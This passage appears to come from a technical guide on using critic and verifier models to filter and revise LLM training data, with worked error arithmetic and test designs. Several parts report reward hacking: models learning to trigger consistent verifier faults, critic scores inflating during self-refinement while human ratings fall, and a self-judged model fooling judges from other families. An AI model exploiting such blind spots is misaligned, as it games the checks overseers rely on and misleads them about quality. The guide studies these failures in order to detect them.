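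Combining two kinds of check can work better than using either alone. Qwen2 1.5B gained 5.3 points when it kept the answers it assigned the highest probability of being correct, and 2.8 points when it instead reasoned in writing and scored each answer out of ten. It gained 7.7 points when it kept only answers that passed both checks.

Filtering removes data and also changes the mix of requests. Suppose half the requests are easy, with 95 per cent of first answers right, and half are hard, with 45 per cent right. The example critic keeps 78 per cent of the easy ones and 58 per cent of the hard ones, so hard requests fall from half of the dataset to 43 per cent. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) analyses the same trade-off mathematically for linear regression, a simple kind of model, where verification also affects the error in the accepted answers, the number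 of examples that remain and the spread of inputs they cover.

A team can also revise the flagged answers, check them again and discard those that fail. The table compares the options for 1,000 of the weaker model's answers, using the rates from the first example.

| What the team does with flagged answers | Examples left | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them as they are | 1,000 | 70.0% |
| Revises them once and keeps them all | 1,000 | 73.4% |
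| Revises them once and discards those flagged again | 878 | 79.7% |
| Discards them without revision | 680 | 82.4% |

The third option is close to what SPRI would do if it saved its scores and dropped requests that never passed. It keeps 198 more examples than plain filtering, and accuracy is less than three points lower. Discarding is simpler and gives cleaner data when requests are easy to collect, but revision is more useful when the team needs the hard requests.

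### Training on the critic's verdicts

The base model's errors change when it is trained repeatedly on outputs the critic accepts, or when the critic's verdicts are used as the reward in reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters filter their own answers to school maths problems. They then trained the models on the remaining answers and repeated the process. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of every size.

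The answers also became less varied. For the 7B model, the chance of getting at least one right answer rose when a few answers were sampled but fell when many were. Song and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't recognise some rare correct answers, so training removed them and the model settled on wrong ones.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how blind spots build up. It splits a model's errors into those that the verifier can detect and those to which it is blind. Each round of training removes a fixed fraction of the detectable errors. The blind ones change as follows:

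blind errors next round = blind errors now − γ × (detectable errors removed) + α × (blind errors now)

γ reflects how much learning to avoid detectable errors also prevents blind ones, and α how much training on the model's own accepted answers reinforces blind errors. Suppose that 18 in 100 answers contain detectable errors and 12 contain blind ones, that each round removes half of the detectable errors, and that γ and α are both 0.1. Over four rounds, the total falls from 30 to 21.3, 17.6 and 16.4, then rises to 16.6, with blind errors making up more than nine-tenths of those that remain. The critic flags fewer answers in every round, so the model appears to improve steadily when judged by the critic's scores.

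The paper acknowledges that reinforcement can't continue at a constant rate forever and that the fixed set of blind errors is its least realistic assumption. In its calculation over eight rounds, self-training left more errors than training on corrections alone would have, but fewer than the original number of blind errors.

Random mistakes by the critic do much less damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on test results for its code, with random errors added to the verdicts. The best average score in training was 0.892 when 5 per cent of passes and 5 per cent of failures had the wrong verdict, and 0.869 when 30 per cent of each did. At 50 per cent, where the verdicts carry no information, it was 0.781, which is presumably not far from what the model could already do. Most of these scores come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

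Random critic errors mostly cancel out over thousands of examples, but a model can learn to exploit a consistent one. For example, a critic might accept any reply to an upset person that begins by validating their feelings. If one reply in twenty begins that way before training, the critic's error rate looks low. But training rewards those replies even when the rest of the reply is bad, and soon most replies begin that way.

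*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) demonstrated this effect with deliberately faulty verifiers. The damage from a fault depended mainly on how often the behaviour that triggered it appeared at the start of training and how strongly that behaviour correlated with correct answers. In another test, a verifier that accepted slightly wrong numerical answers was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers by the end of training. The results were worse when it accepted errors only on one side of the true value, apparently because this pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates. A verifier's average error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its effect.

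*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers in reinforcement learning, similarly concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can learn to trigger cause it to stall or collapse. A team should therefore check which wrong answers its critic accepts, because a few errors of the same kind can do more harm than many scattered ones.

### A small model trained on its own revisions

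In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Xue Zhang (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than Anthropic used. After some training in following instructions, the model criticised and revised its own answers to harmful questions, then trained on about 10,000 of the revisions. In a second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each question, GPT-4o chose the less harmful one, and the model trained on 5,000 of these pairs with DPO.

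The success rate of harmful requests fell from 71 per cent before training to 42 per cent after. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in two-turn conversations, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28, while the first-turn score dropped from 6.84 to 6.63.

The finished model also showed signs of collapse. In one answer it kept repeating its closing lines, which thanked the user, offered more help and wished them a great day with a smiley. Xue Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned the repetition and applied it to whole sentences.

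In the formula, *t* was close to zero for this fault. The principles concerned harm, and a string of smileys isn't harmful, so they gave no grounds for criticizing it. The second stage used GPT-4o, a far stronger model, but it didn't remove the emojis either, because GPT-4o also judged the answers only for harmlessness. A more capable critic with the same instructions might not have flagged the emojis either.

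In the paper, Xue Zhang recommends having a more advanced model oversee the critiques and revisions and clean up the text before training, but didn't test this. The conclusion that small models struggle with self-improvement is also uncertain, because the experiment didn't include a larger model for comparison or a run in which another model wrote the critiques. A simple program that removes repeated emojis might have been enough. Before fine-tuning, a team should search its data for repeated phrases and characters, which takes little effort and doesn't depend on the critic noticing them.

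### Where the formula breaks down

The formula applies only to answers that are either right or wrong. A reply to a grieving person can be warmer but less practical than the last draft, and people may disagree about which is better. Bilal and colleagues, who tested only maths, caution that self-refinement may work less well where the criteria are ambiguous.

Reitich notes that the accounting doesn't require a single correct answer, only a yes-or-no rule applied the same way before and after revision. A team could therefore check each principle separately. In the earlier example about missing a sister's wedding, the revision fixed "by phone or in person" but left "soon" unmet. Counting such changes over a few hundred drafts would give *tr* and *fh* for each principle. But the counts measure only adherence, so if the principles were badly chosen, a reply could score better on all of them and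 still be worse overall.

The rates also don't stay fixed. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that, without access to the correct answers, rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a strong one. If *t* fell that far in the first example, the break-even point would drop from 79 per cent to about 52. The critic would then lower the accuracy of a base model that was right 70 per cent of the time, whereas at the original rates it would have helped.

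The same verifier rejected 49 per cent of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 per cent for the easiest quarter. A filter like that would remove many of the examples the base model has most to learn from.

The repair rate can fall too. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models repaired a larger share of their own errors than a stronger one. Of GPT-3.5's errors, 62 per cent were calculation slips, which a model can often fix by checking its work. Only 22 per cent of the errors made by the stronger model, DeepSeek, were of this kind, and more of them came from how it had set up the problem. If a base model changes in the same way as it improves, *p* rises while *t* and *r* fall, and all three changes make the critic less useful.

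Even a change in the mix of requests can make old measurements misleading. Reitich used rates from one set of arithmetic problems to predict accuracy on another. The predictions were off by less than one percentage point on average when both sets had the same mix of difficulty, but by about seven when the new set contained only one difficulty level. A team should measure its rates on the requests it expects, and remeasure them after each round of fine-tuning.

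Finally, a correct critique doesn't help if the base model can't act on it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tests this by telling models truthfully whether their answers to four-option questions were right. This feedback is equivalent to a critic with *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, yet it raised accuracy by only 1.1 to 7.4 points more than self-reflection did. The share of errors that models then corrected varied widely. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would correct a third of its errors on average, so much of even a respectable correction rate may be due to chance.

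*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses a formula equivalent to the one above and makes a related point about facts. If a checker flags a wrong statement about an obscure substance without supplying the correct information, a model that never learned the fact will almost never correct the statement. Because *r* is then near zero, finding more errors brings no gain, but every false alarm can still spoil a right answer. The team should then give the critic a reliable reference or use its verdicts only to discard examples.

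## Testing whether the critic is doing the work

A loop with a useless critic can still improve its answers, because the base model gets another attempt at each one. Comparing first drafts with final answers therefore can't show that the critic helped. With a few hundred stored requests, a team can run five smaller tests before deciding whether a full experiment is worth running.

### Replacing the critique

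The most direct test keeps the drafts, the base model and the revision prompt the same and changes only the critique. Kim and colleagues ran this test on the critic they had trained with TAIScore, their reward for advice the base model follows. Qwen3 8B revised its WritingBench drafts, scored out of 100, under four conditions.

| What Qwen3 8B received with its draft | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| No critique, only a request to improve the draft | 0.97 |
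| The same general advice for every draft, on clarity, relevance and so on | 1.01 |
| A critique that the critic had written for a different draft | 0.55 |
| The critic's own critique of the draft | 2.78 |

About a third of the critic's gain came from the second attempt alone. The mismatched critiques helped less than no critique, which rules out the idea that any text in the style of a good critique improves the model's second attempt.

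The untrained 120B critic looks much weaker against this baseline. Its gain of 1.49 points is only 0.52 points more than the base model gained with no critique.

Li and colleagues ran a similar check on ECHO, whose base model carries out tasks in simulated environments. After a first attempt, the model tried each task eight more times, either with critiques or from scratch. Late in training, retries with critiques raised the average score in the online shop by 7.54 points, compared with 0.23 for plain retries. In the simulated laboratory, the gains were 3.78 and 0.34. These gaps are much wider than TAIScore's, but ECHO's critic also saw the official score of the first attempt, which the model didn't have when it retried from scratch. Giving the base model the score without a critique would show how much of the gap comes from the score.

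The critic fails this test if its real critiques help no more than generic or mismatched ones. This happened in an experiment in Donghwan Kim's *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026). A Gemini model converted images of tables into HTML, and the same model scored each result, listed its errors and tried again, seven times in all. On financial tables, the average similarity to the correct HTML fell from 0.792 to 0.772. On the 99 tables that also went through a loop without the error lists, the change in similarity was practically the same with or without them. The lists reduced the share of consecutive versions that were identical from 84 to 54 per cent, but the extra changes didn't bring the tables any closer to the correct ones.

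If a critic fails, the base model may not be following good critiques. Li and colleagues checked for this by using Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge, from each attempt, critique and retry, whether the retry had fixed the fault named in the critique. About 75 per cent of retries had fixed it early in training, and at least 90 per cent later. A low figure would suggest that the problem lies with the base model, or that the critiques are too hard for it to follow.

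A pipeline like SPRI needs two changes to the test. SPRI revises only the drafts that the critic rejects, so the real critic should choose the drafts for every condition to keep them the same. SPRI's prompt for revising a response also leaves out the principles, so a real critique might do better only because it repeats one. To check this, the team can add a condition in which the base model receives the principles again but no critique. If that works as well as the real critique, adding the principles to the prompt can replace the critic in the second stage.

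### Counting the answers that got worse

A small average change can hide the fact that many tables got worse. On a second set of tables, from more varied documents, Donghwan Kim found that the average score rose by only 0.002 after the seven revisions. But 20.6 per cent of the tables had improved and 25.7 per cent had got worse, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On the financial tables, 23.9 per cent improved and 41.6 per cent got worse. More than a tenth of all the financial tables lost over 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1.

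A team should therefore count improved, unchanged and degraded answers separately, as Du and colleagues did for CriticGen. GPT-5 scored each answer before and after revision on the criterion the revision was meant to address.

| Model that criticised and rewrote the answer | Improved | Unchanged | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 56.71% | 15.87% | 27.42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.49% | 19.75% | 10.76% |
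| CriticGen, trained from Qwen2.5 7B | 73.17% | 20.11% | 6.72% |

The untrained Qwen model could achieve most of CriticGen's improvements. Training added fewer than four percentage points to the share of improved answers, but cut the share of degraded ones by more than a third. This reduction matters most when the base model is already usually right.

Du and colleagues also trained a smaller version to rewrite answers without first writing a score, a reason or a suggestion. It improved 62.35 per cent of answers, compared with 73.54 per cent for the full version. Leaving out only the reasons (60.48 per cent) or only the suggestions (61.57 per cent) was apparently no better than leaving out the whole critique.

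These results probably overstate how well CriticGen works, because GPT-5 wrote CriticGen's training examples and then graded its revisions. GPT-5 also judged one criterion at a time, so a rewrite that fixed the arithmetic but muddled the explanation could count as an improvement. In a pipeline with several principles, the outside judge should compare whole answers.

The result is bad if revision makes nearly as many answers worse as it improves. The team should also count both for revisions made without a critique. If nearly as many answers get worse without a critique as with one, the rewriting is mainly at fault. Donghwan Kim reduced this kind of damage by instructing the model to keep the existing HTML unless the image clearly called for a change. In a loop without feedback, the number of tables with large losses fell from 17 to 4 out of 476. The average didn't improve, and in a smaller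 exploratory test, the instruction didn't reliably prevent damage when feedback was restored. SPRI's instruction not to deviate from the original response may have similar effects and limits.

The loop could also discard revisions that the critic scores lower than the draft. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) keeps a rewrite only if a judge approves it. Its fifth answer beat its second 81 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when the model rewrote without a judge. A judge similar to the one in the loop would tend to confirm its choices, so the comparison depends on who decides the wins. Donghwan Kim measured against the correct HTML and found no such rule that improved on the first output for both sets of tables. On the financial tables, the only rules that avoided harm were so strict that they accepted no revisions.

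### Judging from outside the loop

The critic's own scores are poor evidence that the critic helps. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied how those scores change over several rounds. *Reward hacking* means raising a measured score without improving what it is supposed to measure. It usually comes up in training, but this study involved no training.

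The researchers took 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored and criticised each essay and another rewrote it. Both used a rubric covering grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. People with a background in the humanities graded the essays by the same rubric. Each essay had three graders, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay.

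GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round, and then levelled off. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4 in both roles, its scores were still inflated, but the human ratings recovered in later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score the essays without seeing the earlier rounds, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the refinement loop, not simply from using a model as judge. The inflation was clear when the writer and critic saw the same number of earlier rounds, even just one, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The same model played both roles throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a separate critic would have prevented the inflation.

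The next step is to add an outside judge from a third model family, though it can share the critic's mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3 4B answered school maths problems without reasoning first, judged its own answers, and was trained on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Models from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers, with Llama's rate rising from 48 to 57 per cent and Gemma's from 76 to 92. Even when all three models had to accept an answer, 55 per cent of the wrong ones passed in the most favourable of three runs.

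The low accuracy was deliberate, and it left many wrong answers to exploit. When the model could reason first and was right 84 per cent of the time, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 percentage points. The effect can also occur without training. In a programming test, Zhou had a judge choose one of 16 programs. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 points, while the share of working programs rose from 27 to 29 per cent.

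Zhou found a way to make a judge accept fewer wrong answers to questions with definite answers. Qwen3 4B still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution while checking it, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was checking. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, and a smaller judge did slightly worse with it. For open-ended requests, the nearest equivalent would be an outside judge that writes its own criteria before reading the reply, which Zhou leaves to future work.

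For such requests, people still have to read a sample. They should compare the draft with the final answer in random order, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the final answer in 60 of 100 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent, so detecting a modest effect takes several hundred pairs. The team can use the same sample to check the outside judge, as long as it didn't use that sample to adjust the judge's prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched the human labels exactly in 80 per cent of the 15 cases used for tuning, but in only 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54.

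If the critic's score rises from round to round while human preference stays near 50 per cent, the team should use the score as a stopping signal at most, and never report it as a measure of quality.

### Logging the pass rate

The share of first drafts that the critic accepts takes no extra work to record, and it limits how much revision can raise the average score. If the critic accepts 97 of 100 drafts and each of the other three gains a full point on a ten-point scale, the average rises by 0.03. The principles and the responses need separate records, because a critic can be strict in one stage and accept everything in the other.

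An acceptance rate near 100 per cent may mean that the drafts are good or that the critic is lenient. The team can tell which by giving the critic drafts from a much weaker model. If the critic accepts those about as often, it adds little beyond extra computation. If it rejects most of them, the base model may not need a critic for these requests.

A lower rate isn't proof of good judgement either. In the notation of the error formula,

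pass rate = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)

Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 96 per cent of right answers and 65 per cent of wrong ones. Since 21 per cent of the answers were right, it accepted 72 per cent overall. It let through about two-thirds of the mistakes even though it rejected more than a quarter of all answers, which might look strict.

The team should also score the same drafts more than once. Donghwan Kim's judge gave the same score all three times for only 68.6 per cent of inputs, even with its randomness set to zero. If many drafts pass on one call and fail on the next, which drafts get revised depends partly on chance.

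### Planting bad principles

The tests so far mostly concern responses, but a critic in a pipeline like SPRI must also catch bad principles. Zhan and colleagues measured how much principles on the wrong subject harm the responses, but not whether the critic would have rejected those principles.

A planted-principle test does that directly. The team collects a few hundred sets of principles that people have checked, and prepares several versions of each:

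- The *untouched* version shows how often the critic rejects good principles.
- The *irrelevant* version contains the principles for a different request.
- The *lenient* version is clear and on topic, but almost any answer would meet it. For the question about life in Arizona, it might say "Describe at least one aspect of daily life in the state."
- The *mixed* version replaces one good principle with a lenient or irrelevant one.

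The critic scores every version with its usual prompt and isn't told that any principles were planted. People should choose the original sets, because using sets the critic has already accepted would make its false alarm rate look too low. They also need to agree on which principles are bad. Du and colleagues' two raters agreed only moderately on how relevant a rubric was (0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so two people should label the planted principles independently and drop the doubtful ones.

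Suppose the critic rejects 10 per cent of the untouched sets, 90 per cent of the irrelevant ones and 15 per cent of the lenient ones. It can recognise the wrong topic, but it barely distinguishes a lenient standard from a good one. The base model could then satisfy the second stage without writing a good answer. The first remedy to try is to have the critic attempt to write a poor answer that meets every principle. A high rejection rate for the untouched sets is also bad, because good principles are then revised needlessly.

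The team should also look at the revised principles for the sets the critic rejects. A critic may give the lenient Arizona principle a low score and then suggest only more polite wording.

### Six conditions at equal cost

None of these tests separates the value of the critic from that of the principles, and neither do SPRI's published experiments. Separating them takes six conditions: no critic, self-critique and a separate critic, each with and without generated principles. The table shows one way to give every condition six calls. A "plain revision" is a request to improve the text, with no critique provided.

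| | Without generated principles | With generated principles |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | Draft, five plain revisions | Principles, one plain revision of them, draft, three plain revisions |
| Self-critique | Draft, critique, revision, critique, revision, plain revision | Principles, critique, revision, draft, critique, revision |
| Separate critic | As for self-critique, with the other model's critiques | As for self-critique, with the other model's critiques |

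The number of rounds is fixed, so refinement continues even if the critic passes every draft. Self-critique should run in a fresh call with the same prompt as the separate critic. All three conditions in a column should start from the same first text to reduce the effect of chance on the comparison. An outside judge and a sample of human readers then compare the final answers. The team should also record the computation used, because a critic much larger than the base model uses more of it for the same number of calls.

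A seventh condition is worth adding, in which the model writes three independent drafts and the critic scores each one to pick the best. This also takes six calls. The comparison comes from the JETTS benchmark in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), which counts refinement as worthwhile only if it beats both a single ordinary answer and the judge's pick from several independent answers. The judge picks from as many answers as the refinement loop produces, which is *N*(*M* + 1) if the loop revises each of *N* drafts *M* times. One draft with two revisions, for instance, has to beat the judge's pick from three drafts. If picking from three drafts matches the result of revising with the separate critic, the team needs the critic's scores but not its advice.

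The pattern across the six conditions suggests what to keep.

| Pattern in the outside judgements | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Principles help, and the critic makes no difference | Keep the principles and drop the critic |
| Both kinds of critique help equally | Critique works, but it doesn't need a second model |
| Only the separate critic helps | The second model is worth paying for |
| The separate critic helps much more with principles than without | The critic needs a written standard, or it improves the principles themselves |
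| The separate critic helps only without principles | The critique and the principles supply the same guidance, so use the cheaper one |
| All six conditions score about the same | Neither part adds anything beyond repeated attempts |
| Self-critique scores lower than no critic | The base model is talking itself out of good answers |

Suppose the separate critic adds 0.3 points without principles and 0.8 with them. The extra 0.5 could come from better principles or from better critiques of the response. To find out which, the team can save the final principles from the separate-critic condition and give them to the base model without any further critique. If most of the 0.5 remains, the critic helped mainly by improving the principles, and the team can drop the critique of the response.

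Measuring the difference between two gains takes roughly twice as many requests as measuring one gain with the same precision. The 30 posts in SPRI's emotional-support task could reveal a large effect of the critic, but probably not whether that effect depends on the principles. If the separate critic did better, the result wouldn't show whether its model family, size or training made the difference. Adding a trained copy of the base model as another critic would help separate the effect of training from that of model family.
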